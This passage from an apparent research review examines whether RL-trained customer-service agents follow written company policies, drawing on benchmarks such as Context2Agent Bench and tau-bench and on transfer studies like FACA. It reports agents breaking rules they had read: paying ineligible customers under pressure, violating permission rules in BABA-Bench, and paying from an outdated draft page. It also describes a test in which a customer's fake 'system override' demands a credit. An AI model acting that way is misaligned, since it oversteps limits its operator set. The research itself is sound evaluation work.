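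Near this boundary, luck mattered a lot. The model learned to switch for none of the nine test rules in 138 of 210 runs, for all nine in 53, and for only some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned to try the other tool in general.

The best predictor was the expected number of groups containing at least one attempt that switches and wins:

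D = Σ r × (1 − (1 − q_i)^N)

Here q_i is the original model's chance of switching and winning on problem i, N is the number of attempts per group, and r is how often each problem appears. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch, and about 80 gave it a 90% chance. Large groups did badly on the same total number of attempts because they covered too few problems. A run with groups of 256 included only 400 problems, and if 5% of chests have changed, the hammer can win in only about 20 of them. One of 10 such runs succeeded, compared with nine of 10 with groups of four. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all 10 runs succeeded. With the switch in one of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs succeeded on four to eight times the standard budget.

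This experiment differs greatly from customer service. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the puzzle language had 108 words. More importantly, the models learned from their own failures that a rule had changed, whereas a customer-service agent gets the new rule in writing before it acts. The agent may then get no sign of failure, because the cancellation tool accepts forbidden cancellations. The experiment doesn't show how RL affects the weight a model gives to written instructions. But it makes it less likely that RL strengthens familiar habits by default, and it suggests that the outcome depends on how often training rewards departing from them.

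One small check used a real pretrained model, OLMo-3-7B. After one failure, its final version switched 95% of the time for rules with weak priors and 74% of the time for rules with strong ones. It switched more often than the version before post-training. The researchers didn't run RL on the model because it couldn't play whole games reliably enough.

### Policies that change after deployment

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan et al., 2026) tests what happens when a company revises its rules. A "builder" model reads the company's documents, internal chats and software manual, then writes a support agent. The company changes its policies in five later stages, and the builder must update the agent each time. The finished agents serve simulated customers on 668 test tickets, and a program checks the resulting records and actions.

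One of the companies is a fictional airline, Skyway Air, with over 10,000 documents. Devanathan and colleagues gave the airline its own thresholds, deadlines and labels so that general knowledge of airlines wouldn't be enough. Some tickets test values just on either side of a limit, such as delays of 179 and 180 minutes. Others come in pairs with the same opening message but different facts and outcomes, so an agent that guesses will fail at least one of the two.

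The other main company, Redwood Inference, sells access to language models. Its documents grow from 26 to 79 over the six stages, and one change moves responsibility for leaked keys to the security team. A third set of tickets tests Redwood's rules when the documents have faults, such as rules scattered over several pages.

Every finished agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results compare how well models build agents and don't show which model is best at following an unexpected rule. On Skyway, Claude Opus 5.5 led from the first stage by writing short, current notes. GPT-6.1 Sol retained nearly every rule but also many outdated drafts, and finished in the middle. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dismissed the internal chats as distractions, though some contained rules. At one stage of Redwood, Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked for updates by file date, missed newly added pages and dropped sharply.

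The results for changed rules are more relevant. This table gives the percentage of Skyway tickets that agents resolved, across all builders.

| How the agent stored and found rules | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 59 | 53 | 55 |
| Rewritten notes, file search | 57 | 56 | 51 |
| Rewritten prompts and workflows | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| Original documents, file search | 56 | 52 | 45 |
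| Rewritten notes, search index | 49 | 45 | 46 |
| Original documents, search index | 47 | 41 | 34 |

With the original documents, agents did seven points worse on changed rules than on unchanged ones. With rewritten material, they did between five points worse and two points better. Skyway is fictional, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no training on its earlier policies, so agents could only have gotten the old rules from the files. Rewriting the notes removes most of the old rules. On tickets where agents had every rule they needed, their success rate fell from about seven in ten to one in three when they also had six or more outdated versions of rules.

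Skyway raised its compensation for delays from $150 to $175 in the third stage. After that, no agent paid the old $150 in 288 attempts at the two tickets that appear in every stage. One agent paid $200, an amount it had found on an outdated draft page.

Skyway's unusual thresholds prevent lucky guesses, but they don't measure how much agents' expectations about airlines interfere. That would require testing agents on the same tickets under a second policy with ordinary airline thresholds. If agents did equally well under both policies, their expectations wouldn't matter much.

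### Why agents paid ineligible customers

In one Skyway ticket, the airline cancels a flight five days in advance, and the customer takes the replacement flight but asks for compensation, adding "Please skip the usual steps and just process it." Skyway pays compensation only if it gives less than 72 hours' notice. Agents paid in 27 of 36 attempts, always in their first turn. The agent's files contained the rule in 31 of the attempts, and agents paid in 23 of those. In another ticket, a man asks for a family exception on his sister's booking, and agents refunded it in 34 of 36 attempts.

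In one of the failed attempts, the agent paid exactly $150, Skyway's own amount at the time, so it had evidently used the policy for the amount and misapplied the condition. That suggests the model's expectations didn't simply override the text. A model might still expect five days' notice to qualify, since airlines often compensate passengers for late cancellations and European Union law generally sets the limit at two weeks' notice. An agent that refused had calculated the notice period as 119 hours. All six successful attempts came from agents with rewritten notes or workflows, and Devanathan and colleagues found that refusals were concentrated in those with step-by-step checklists of conditions. They attribute the failures to the model's bias towards being helpful, together with payment tools that don't check eligibility.

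Haste may also be part of the problem. In another ticket, the customer first says that two passengers flew and would correct this to one in a later message. No agent passed in 144 attempts. In 128 of the 141 attempts with transcripts, the agent issued a credit, and in 100 of those it did so in the first turn. Because these agents issued the credit before they had the facts, their failures don't necessarily show that they expected a different rule.

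In another 144 attempts, the same model never paid a $500 credit when a customer's message included a fake "system override" ordering it to. In 24 of those attempts, the agent's builder had left out Skyway's rule against obeying such text. The model's training agreed with the company's policy here, so the agent behaved correctly with or without the rule.

Other benchmarks show agents breaking rules they have read. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arrange medical care for simulated patients, and in 29% of the runs where the agent read a permission rule, it still committed a permission violation. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) puts a purchasing rule in the system prompt and adds pressure from the surrounding company. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations by twelve models, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning.

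*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) separates the causes better by comparing the same rules in workplace documents and in user instructions. Twelve open models broke a rule more often when it appeared in a document. An unusual rule should be equally unexpected in either place, so the models' expectations about its content can't explain the difference. The models seem to have given more weight to the user's instructions.

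A failed counterfactual pair could have any of these causes, so it helps to ask the agent about the rule separately. Liu and colleagues did this in a copy of the conversation before the agent's first action, so the answer couldn't affect the run. GPT-6 Astra identified the rule in 97.3% of computer tasks but completed only 57.7%. Some of the remaining failures probably happened because the software was hard to operate, which is less of a problem for an agent that can cancel a ticket with one tool call.

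Two small edits to the Skyway cancellation would help show why the agent paid. The first removes the customer's request to skip the usual steps. If the agent then refuses, the pressure was responsible. If it still pays, the second edit moves the cancellation to 30 days before the flight, when no one would ordinarily expect compensation. An agent applying the wrong threshold should now refuse, while one that never checks the notice period will still pay.

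## Does training on airline and retail service carry over to other businesses?

Several research groups have used RL to train a customer-service agent in one or two businesses and then tested it in others. Their results show how much of the agent's improvement remains when the company, tools and rules all change at once. None of the groups edited a policy, so the results can't show directly whether the agent's behavior follows the policy text.

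Two of the experiments have nearly the same design. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who developed MUA-RL, ran RL on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and tested the agents on telecom. Zhao, Wen and colleagues reused the first team's SFT conversations and RL domains, and tested on telecom and banking. They also added feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA), which gives the agent credit for the customer's reactions as well as for the final result.

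Two other groups each trained in a single τ-bench domain. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used retail tasks in which the tools often fail. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) used airline tasks and adjusted the reward for each type of tool call according to how well that type predicted success.

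The remaining two papers each built a simulated business for training. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated complaints to a food-delivery company, and *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online seller of PC parts.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each model solved. A dash means that there is no such score.

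| Study | Model | RL method | RL domains | Test domain | Original model | SFT only | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Outcome only | Airline, retail | τ² telecom | 4.4 | 2.6 | 30.7 |
| Zhao, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | FACA | Airline, retail | τ² telecom | 4.4 | 2.6 | 41.2 |
| Zhao, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Outcome only | Airline, retail | τ² telecom | 2.6 | 1.8 | 26.3 |
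| Zhao, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | FACA | Airline, retail | τ² telecom | 2.6 | 1.8 | 83.6 |
| Zhao, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | FACA | Airline, retail | τ³ banking | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Zhao, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | FACA | Airline, retail | τ³ banking | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Outcome only | Airline, retail | τ² telecom | 19.1 | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Outcome only | Airline, retail | τ² telecom | 29.9 | 23.5 | 33.4 |
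| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Outcome only | Airline, retail | τ² telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | With tool failures | Retail | Airline, with tool failures | 30.7 | – | 33.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | With tool failures | Retail | τ² telecom, with tool failures | 19.3 | – | 20.2 |
| Modecrua and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Calibrated rewards | Airline | Retail | – | – | 77.4 |
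| Modecrua and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Calibrated rewards | Airline | Telecom | – | – | 32.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | With a voucher budget | Food delivery | τ² retail | 44.7 | 43.9 | 47.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | With a voucher budget | Food delivery | τ² airline | 16.0 | 20.0 | 28.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | With a voucher budget | Food delivery | τ² telecom | 17.5 | 20.2 | 24.6 |
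| Mehta and colleagues | GLM 4.6 | Graded by rubric | PC-parts shop | τ² retail | 68.7 | – | 76.1 |

### Results that stay in the same business

The table leaves out some of these groups' best-known results because they don't involve a new domain. For example, Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on all 50 airline and 115 retail tasks in the original τ-bench, which raised its score from 23.5% to 45.4% on τ² airline and from 50.2% to 67.3% on τ² retail. The τ² versions change some of the tools and rules but keep the same airline and shop, so an agent that had memorized the old rules would still be right most of the time. In telecom, the same training raised the score by only 3.5 points.

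Modecrua and colleagues' main result is similar. After they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on τ-bench airline, its score on τ² airline rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. They say the two sets of tasks don't overlap, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the gain, but memorized rules still could.

Synthetic data doesn't remove this problem. Chen and colleagues used 1,339 retail tasks, 1,225 of them from a synthetic extension of τ² retail, and held out 402 of the 1,339 for testing. The held-out tasks have new requests, but they are set in the same shop the agent trained on. If a developer trains an agent on thousands of generated airline and retail conversations and then reports τ-bench airline and retail scores, those scores show very little about whether the agent reads its policy, even if none of the test tasks appeared in training.

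### What the agents learned from before RL

Before RL, the agents in both airline-and-retail studies had learned from SFT conversations in nine other scenarios. Zhao, Wang and colleagues invented five of these. For each, they simplified a real business, designed a database and tools, and had language models write the tool descriptions and a policy, which people then corrected. One language model played the agent, another played the customer, and a third simulated the tools' responses using a small synthetic database. The other four scenarios used real software servers. Zhao, Wen and colleagues used the public version of the dataset, which has 1,580 conversations.

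So these agents had practiced under several policies, which makes it harder to attribute their telecom scores to airline and retail training alone. But the SFT conversations probably didn't teach them telecom's rules, because the SFT version scored lower on telecom than the original model in six of seven comparisons across both studies. Zhao, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to habits specific to the example domains, which would be rule memorization or something close to it.

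Most of the gain from the RL stage came from undoing this damage. RL raised telecom scores by 9 to 13 points over the SFT versions but by only about 3 over the original models, which is three or four more of the 114 tasks solved. Qwen3-32B trained with RL alone scored 28.1% on telecom, almost the same as with both stages.

The improvement is larger when partial progress counts. A telecom task can have several conditions to satisfy, and the average share that Qwen3-32B satisfied rose from 23.7% to 45.1% after training, while the share of tasks it solved completely rose by 3.5 points. The trained agent evidently got further into the repairs, but it may have followed the support manual better or just persisted longer. During RL, the agents became less likely to transfer customers to a human, and their conversations grew longer before leveling off at 21 to 23 turns. An agent that gives up less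 often should complete more steps under almost any policy.

### How FACA uses the customer's reactions

Ordinary GRPO gives every part of a conversation the same credit. FACA divides the conversation into segments, each containing everything the agent does between two customer messages, including its tool calls. The model playing the customer writes its next message and picks a label for its reaction, but the agent sees only the message.

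FACA converts the label into a number, f:

- f = +1 if the customer confirms a proposal, provides a fact the agent asked for, or ends the conversation satisfied.
- f = 0 if the reply is vague or malformed.
- f = −1 if the customer asks for clarification, challenges a proposal, or has a change of mind.

Training then compares f across attempts at the same task that have reached the same segment number, using the same formula that GRPO applies to rewards. This gives a reaction advantage, and the total for every agent token in the segment is

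A = A_outcome + 0.5 × A_reaction

Suppose the agent fails all eight attempts at a task, so outcome-only GRPO has nothing to learn from. But if six customers provided the requested fact after the third segment, one was vague and one challenged the agent, the mean of f is 0.625 and its standard deviation is about 0.70. Multiplying the normalized values by 0.5 gives the third segment an advantage of about +0.27 in the six smooth attempts, −0.45 in the vague one and −1.17 in the challenged one. Groups in which all eight attempts had the same outcome were common during FACA training, making up 39% of groups for the 8B model and 31% for the 14B model.

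At each model size, Zhao, Wen and colleagues trained three agents with FACA and three with outcome-only RL, all from the same SFT model and with the same simulated customer. The difference between the methods on telecom tasks was much larger than the variation between runs. At 14B, the FACA agents solved 92, 96 and 98 of the 114 τ² telecom tasks, and the outcome-only agents solved 28, 30 and 32.

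In a single-run comparison at 8B, the extra credit helped only when it reflected what the customer had just done. FACA averaged 47.4% over the τ² and τ³ versions of telecom, against 30.3% for outcome-only RL. Shifting the reactions by one turn, so that each was matched to the wrong segment, reduced FACA's score to 29.4%. Giving the reactions random signs reduced it to 26.3%, and reversing their signs reduced it to 17.1%.

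### Why the starting scores were so low

The jump from 2.6% to 30.7% with outcome-only RL is less impressive than it looks, because studies disagree about how well the original models score. Zhao, Wen and colleagues measured the original Qwen3-8B at 4.4% on τ² telecom, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues got 19.1% from the same model, and Chen and colleagues got 25.4% when all the tools worked. The gap is larger for Qwen3-14B, which scored 2.6% in the FACA study and 29.9% in the MUA-RL study. After outcome-only RL, the two studies report similar scores, between 22% and 33%, so most of the difference between their gains comes from the starting scores.

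The simulated customer may explain some of this, because a customer model that operates the phone better can raise a telecom agent's score. Zhao, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the customer in testing, and Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-235B.

On the corrected τ³ version of telecom, the same 8B agent scored 28.9% after SFT and 29.8% after outcome-only RL. The 14B agent improved much more, from 16.7% to 50.6%. If the 8B agent had learned to read policies in general, we would expect it to improve at least somewhat on both versions.

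FACA's final scores at 14B are high even without considering its low starting point. It scored 83.6% on τ² telecom and 82.7% on τ³, not far below the 89.5% and 91.2% that Chen and colleagues measured on τ² telecom for two strong open models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5.

### The case that FACA improved conversation

The simulated customer doesn't see the agent's policy, its tool calls or their raw results, so it can judge only whether the conversation seems to be going well, not whether the agent applied a rule correctly. As Zhao, Wen and colleagues acknowledge, a customer may challenge a correct refusal, and FACA then counts that against the agent. The final outcome still has more weight overall, but it is hard to see how the customer's reactions would teach an agent to read rules the customer has never seen.

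The distribution of the gains also supports this explanation. At 14B, FACA beat outcome-only RL by an average of 10.2 points over nine test sets, but nearly all of this came from the two telecom sets. The average gain on the other seven, calculated from the published scores, was about 0.4 points. FACA gained 2.0, 4.0 and 0.7 points on the three airline sets, although airline has some of the rules that are hardest to guess, and it scored 6.7 points lower on τ² retail. If FACA had made the agent much better at applying written rules, these domains should have improved more too.

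The agent has to coordinate with the customer more in telecom than in airline or retail, and the telecom customer reports the result of each step. Zhao, Wen and colleagues attribute the gain to this difference. In airline, the customer usually can't tell whether the agent made the right database change, so the customer's next reply contains less useful information.

The benchmark ends a conversation after a certain number of tool errors. In one pair of 14B runs, the FACA agent solved 73 τ² telecom tasks that the outcome-only agent failed, and in 68 of them the outcome-only agent had used up its allowed errors. On τ³, running out of allowed errors accounted for 28 of 48 such failures.

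Two published conversations show how this can happen. In both, the customer's mobile data was slow because the phone was restricted to 2G, airplane mode was on, mobile data was off and a data-saving mode was on. Both agents talked the customer through fixing all four settings. But the outcome-only agent repeatedly tried to operate the phone itself with tools that only the customer had. Its fifth rejected call, an attempt to run the final speed test, ended the conversation just before the customer could confirm that the phone worked. The FACA agent made the same mistake twice, then asked the customer to run the test, which showed 275 megabits per second.

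In this example, the outcome-only agent correctly diagnosed the problem but still scored zero. To avoid the errors, it needed to keep track of its tools, which are listed in its prompt. Keeping track of tools is useful, and arguably a kind of reading, but it has little to do with applying a company's rules. If the original models made the same mistake, that could also explain why their scores were close to zero in this setup.

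FACA also helped in tests that have little to do with an operator's policy. In Pare-Bench, where an assistant anticipates what a phone user needs, the 8B agent trained with FACA solved 15 of 143 scenarios, compared with 9 for the one trained with outcome-only RL. At 14B, the FACA agent solved 19 and the outcome-only agent solved 15. In Co-Gym, where an agent and a user work together on travel plans, literature reviews and data analysis, the share of tasks with a finished result rose from 75.3% to 80.8% at 8B and from 84.3% to 86.5% at 14B.

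### The case that it improved policy reading

Some of the evidence on the other side comes from the agents' mistakes. They wrongly called tools such as check_network_mode_preference and run_speed_test, names that exactly match the customer's tools. These names weren't in the agents' own tool lists, and nothing in airline or retail service resembles them, so the agents most likely took them from the telecom support manual in the prompt. If so, they were using the new document but had missed the part about who operates the phone. Both agents did this, so it doesn't explain FACA's advantage.

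In 49 of the τ² telecom tasks, the customer has trouble with picture messages. The 14B FACA agent solved 41 of these, and the outcome-only agent solved 8. An agent that communicated well but didn't know what to check next would probably get stuck on many of these tasks. The manual contains the necessary checks, so this could be a sign that the FACA agent was following it.

But the agent may already have known enough about phones. In the published conversation, it told the customer to open Settings and then "Network & Internet", added that the menu might differ by phone, and suggested a well-known speed-test website. This sounds more like general help-page advice than one company's procedure. Qwen3's pretraining presumably included a lot of this advice, and RL may have made it easier for the model to use.

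FACA may also encourage the agent to follow a written retail rule that does not affect the benchmark's score, which is to get an explicit yes before any change, because it gives +1 for the customer's yes. In a repeat of the 8B run, the share of customer reactions that confirmed a proposal rose from 26.5% in the first third of training to 37.2% in the last third. This suggests that the agent learned to propose an action and wait for agreement more often. However, this could be a habit that the agent applies whether or not a policy asks for it.

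The 29 telecom tasks about lost service are a better test of policy reading. A suspended line has no service, so these tasks are the most likely to involve the rules about when an agent may lift a suspension. On τ³, the FACA agent solved 20 of them and the outcome-only agent solved 24. On τ², FACA led 23 to 8, but tool errors caused most of the outcome-only agent's failures on that version. FACA's advantage seems to shrink or disappear where permission rules matter most, though these are small numbers from one run of each agent.

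On balance, better coordination with the customer and fewer wasted tool calls seem to explain most of FACA's telecom gain. Removing the support manual from both agents' prompts would be a fairly easy way to test this. If FACA stayed about 57 points ahead at 14B, its advantage couldn't come from using the manual. If the advantage mostly disappeared, the case for policy reading would be much stronger.

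### Why banking scores barely moved

The 8B FACA agents solved 3, 3 and 4 of the 97 banking tasks in their three runs, and the original model solved 3. The 14B FACA agents solved 6, 7 and 8, compared with 3 or 4 for outcome-only RL.

Banking is as new to these agents as telecom, but in banking the agent has to search for its rules before it can apply them. Handling the conversation more smoothly doesn't help much if the agent never finds the relevant document. The low banking scores could therefore come from failed searches rather than an inability to apply the rules. Either way, an 80% score in one new industry is a poor guide to the score in the next.

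### Training on retail or airline alone

Chen and colleagues trained their agent to cope with unreliable tools. Each tool call works normally 60% of the time. The rest usually produce an error, such as a timeout, or return incomplete or false data. After RL on 937 retail tasks, the agent's success rate on 584 airline tasks rose by 2.7 percentage points under the same conditions. In telecom it solved one more task out of 114, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both comparisons rely on a single training run.

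This training probably taught the agent little about applying rules, even in retail. When the tools worked properly, its score on held-out retail tasks was 64.3% before training and 64.5% after. If the training didn't improve how the agent reads policies in retail, there was probably little improvement to carry over to airline tasks.

During training, the retail-trained agent's prompt included a block of text about its tools, with estimates of how often an episode recovers after each kind of failure, alternative tools to try, and some general advice. Chen and colleagues wrote versions of this text for the other domains. The airline version raised the untrained model's score by 5.9 points, from 30.7% to 36.6%, and the retail-trained agent's score by 6.3 points, from 33.4% to 39.7%.

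After training on the retail text, the agent still benefited from the airline text at least as much as the untrained model did. Training on one document doesn't seem to have made it ignore another. The evidence is limited because the general advice is the same in every domain, and because the text covers tool failures rather than what customers are allowed to have. But it is closer to a test of reading than the overall airline score is, because the researchers changed only the text.

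Modecrua and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5-4B agent on airline tasks, and it solved 77.4% of retail tasks and 32.0% of telecom tasks. They describe the retail score as strong zero-shot performance, meaning the agent had no retail training, but their table labels retail as "trained". They don't report the untrained model's scores in either domain, so readers can't calculate the gain from training.

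Scores for a similar older model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, offer only a rough comparison. Chen and colleagues found that, with working tools, it scored 62.0% on τ² airline, 56.1% on retail and 21.1% on telecom. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B scored about the same on airline, 63.8%. If it had also matched the older model in the other two domains, airline training would have added about 21 points in retail and 11 in telecom. But the two models may well differ in those domains, and the studies used different simulated customers.

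### Training on other companies

Gao and colleagues' food-delivery agents did not practice using databases during training. At each turn, they could only reply or issue a voucher. Their reward combined the customer's satisfaction, a language model's rating of each turn, and a penalty for vouchers. The penalty increased whenever the agents issued vouchers in more than 30% of conversations.

Even so, these agents did better than the SFT versions in all three τ² domains at both model sizes. The gains in retail, airline and telecom were 3.5, 8.0 and 4.4 points at 14B, and 5.3, 6.0 and 4.4 points at 7B. Each gain amounts to between three and six tasks, so no single result means much, but their consistency is notable. Gao and colleagues conclude that the training fosters transferable reasoning and helps agents follow complex rules in new domains.

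The airline gains, which were the largest, may have a simpler explanation. An agent sees one conversation at a time, so it can't obey a 30% limit by checking a document alone. It has to store a general reluctance to give vouchers in its weights. That reluctance would also help with the τ² airline policy, because about half of the tasks test whether the agent prevents a forbidden change. Scoring those tasks separately from the tasks that require a change would help check this explanation. If only the refusal tasks improved, a memorized habit would be the more likely cause.

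The PC-parts shop of Mehta and colleagues is the table's clearest example of a new company in a known industry. The agent works with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. Some tasks require it to apply company rules, for example to decide whether a customer can get a refund based on the purchase date, the return window and the product's condition. A language model grades each final answer against criteria written by experts.

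After training on 1,000 of these tasks, GLM 4.6 improved from 25.4% to 36.8% on held-out tasks from the same shop. On τ² retail it rose by 7.4 points, or about eight tasks out of 114. Mehta and colleagues compared conversations from before and after training and found that the trained model handled time limits better. In one task, it had to find orders placed within 30 days after a support ticket. The original model compared the dates inconsistently, while the trained one checked them explicitly. An agent needs this skill to apply a return window of any length correctly.

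The same training also added 6.8 points on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long software tasks such as managing cloud deployments and grading coursework. The trained model took about 33 turns per task there, up from 28. The shop's rules are irrelevant to these tasks, so much of the improvement on τ² retail could come from working more carefully with tools. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the environment and has an interest in showing that training on it transfers. They did not test the agent on airline or telecom, where habits learned in the shop would be less useful.

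## Which training choices help or hurt transfer?

The customer-service studies changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell which training choices mattered. Other researchers have trained an agent in one simulated environment and tested it in others, varying one choice at a time. But most of these environments are games, household chores or web shops, where the agent gets a goal and some possible actions, with no operator's policy limiting what it may do.

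### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. In WebShop, the agent searches an online store for a product that fits a description. In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target without getting the box stuck. ALFWorld is a simulated home with chores such as slicing an apple, and SciWorld is a simulated laboratory with similar but harder tasks.

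The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting versions. One had a short round of RL on WebShop. The other had an SFT warm-up on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the model's own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld.

RL greatly improved performance in the training environment, but scores in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. The table shows results for the version with the SFT warm-up. The last column is an average, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

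| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Gain in training environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu, Guan and colleagues conclude that transfer correlates with two properties of the training environment: the amount of information in each state, measured by its length in characters, and planning complexity, measured by the average number of steps in an attempt. SciWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both, and training on them did the least damage.

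With only four environments, many other properties could fit the same ranking, and the paper calls its evidence indicative. The planning measure is also rather crude. It counts a failed attempt as 50 steps, so the average mostly reflects how often the starting model failed. ALFWorld and SciWorld differ by only 1.5 steps on this measure.

Differences in how much the agents learned don't fully explain why some forgot more than others. Training the Sokoban agent for twice as long raised its gain to 68 points and increased its average loss elsewhere from 3.7 to 4.7 points, which is still less than the ALFWorld agent's loss.

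Realism and surface similarity did not guarantee better transfer. ALFWorld and SciWorld have similar tasks, yet training on ALFWorld cut the SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, cut it only to 13.0%. Training at one airline may still help at another, because Liu, Guan and colleagues tested much larger changes than that. They count even a move from Amazon to eBay as staying in the same domain.

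### Irrelevant text, warm-up and reasoning

One experiment tested whether the amount of information affects transfer by adding irrelevant text to the states in about half of the training attempts. For example, the agent might read that a wall is blue while it looks for an apple. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

The added text raised scores in 11 of 15 comparisons across environments. The average gain over all 15 was 2.8 points, and the largest was on WebShop after training on Sokoban, from 15.0% to 24.8%. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, though, the agent still did worse than before RL.

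The SFT warm-up reduced forgetting in the environments it covered but increased it in Sokoban, which it left out. After RL on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. After RL on WebShop, the Sokoban score barely changed without the warm-up (12.5% to 12.8%) but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. The warm-up's WebShop and ALFWorld examples were the model's own attempts, not filtered for success, so just seeing an environment seems to have helped the model retain its skills there.

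Written step-by-step reasoning made a larger difference. After training on ALFWorld, the agent with the warm-up solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it reasoned before acting, while an agent trained and tested without reasoning solved 1.0%. Within ALFWorld, reasoning didn't always help. Without the warm-up, the agent that reasoned scored 73.0% and the one that didn't scored 77.0%. An agent that acts without reasoning can apparently learn shortcuts that work in one environment but fail in another. Agents without reasoning transferred better in a few cases, mostly on Sokoban.

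### Harder tasks, new environments and training in sequence

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, got a somewhat more favorable result. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text game) and BabyAI (moving around a grid world).

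Agents did well on harder tasks in the same environment. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. This resembles testing a service agent on new customers under a known policy, where memorized rules still work. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones often gave the best results, but on WebShop the 7B model scored higher after training on a random mixture (86.5) than after the easy-to-hard sequence (83.0).

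In unseen environments, the average gain was only 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model, compared with 51 and 41 points in the training environment. Individual results varied widely. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training on BabyAI lowered the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

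BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list. If they are right, training in an environment that always contains the same aid could hurt transfer. But dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model had the same BabyAI training and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

Training in several environments in sequence caused little forgetting. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 from TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score stayed at about 86. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. The order affected scores in environments outside the sequence. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order.

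The two studies' results conflict even where their environments overlap. After ALFWorld training, WebShop scores rose by about six points in both of Xi and colleagues' models and fell in both of Liu, Guan and colleagues' versions. The base models differ, but earlier training probably matters too, because Liu, Guan and colleagues' models had already practiced on WebShop and could lose that recently learned skill. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) makes the related point that many studies comparing SFT and RL measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it gains new ones.

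### Why rewording the tools doesn't force an agent to read

Domain randomization is a technique from robotics in which developers vary the simulator during training so that the real world looks like one more variation. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, applied it to agents that call tools. Their benchmark has 199 single-turn tasks and 22 kinds of change to them, in four groups:

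- Typos in the request, or new wording for the request, tool descriptions or parameter descriptions.
- Extra tools that duplicate or resemble the right one.
- Prices or response times in the tool descriptions, which determine the right tool when the user wants the cheapest or fastest.
- An error message after the agent's first call.

A 3B Qwen2.5 model trained with RL on about 4,000 examples with changes from the first three groups reached 46.3% accuracy on the changed tasks, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on unmodified examples. Both models had about 64% accuracy on the original tasks.

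New wording contributed very little to this gain because models already handled it well. Typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than five points in all 21 models that Zhou and colleagues tested. More importantly, they don't change the right answer. In one example, a request to find the type of a gene mutation is reworded to "identify the kind" of mutation, and the right call is still mutation_type.find. An agent that has memorized which tool goes with which sort of request therefore earns full reward under every paraphrase.

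The same would happen with a policy. If a developer rewords the 24-hour cancellation rule in a hundred ways, an agent that has memorized "24 hours" is right every time. Training on these versions usefully teaches the agent to ignore differences in wording, but reading the policy also requires it to respond to differences in meaning.

The price and speed cases test reading more directly, because the text determines the answer. The model trained on unmodified examples got 18.8% of them right. Training on only the first two groups of changes raised this to 23.0%, and including price and speed cases in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. Most of the improvement came from practice on the price and speed cases.

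Even this may overstate how much the model learned to read. In four of the six types of price and speed cases, the wrong tool has a suffix in its name, such as "_Budget" or "_1". The training data contained the same types of cases, so an agent could learn to avoid suffixes without comparing prices.

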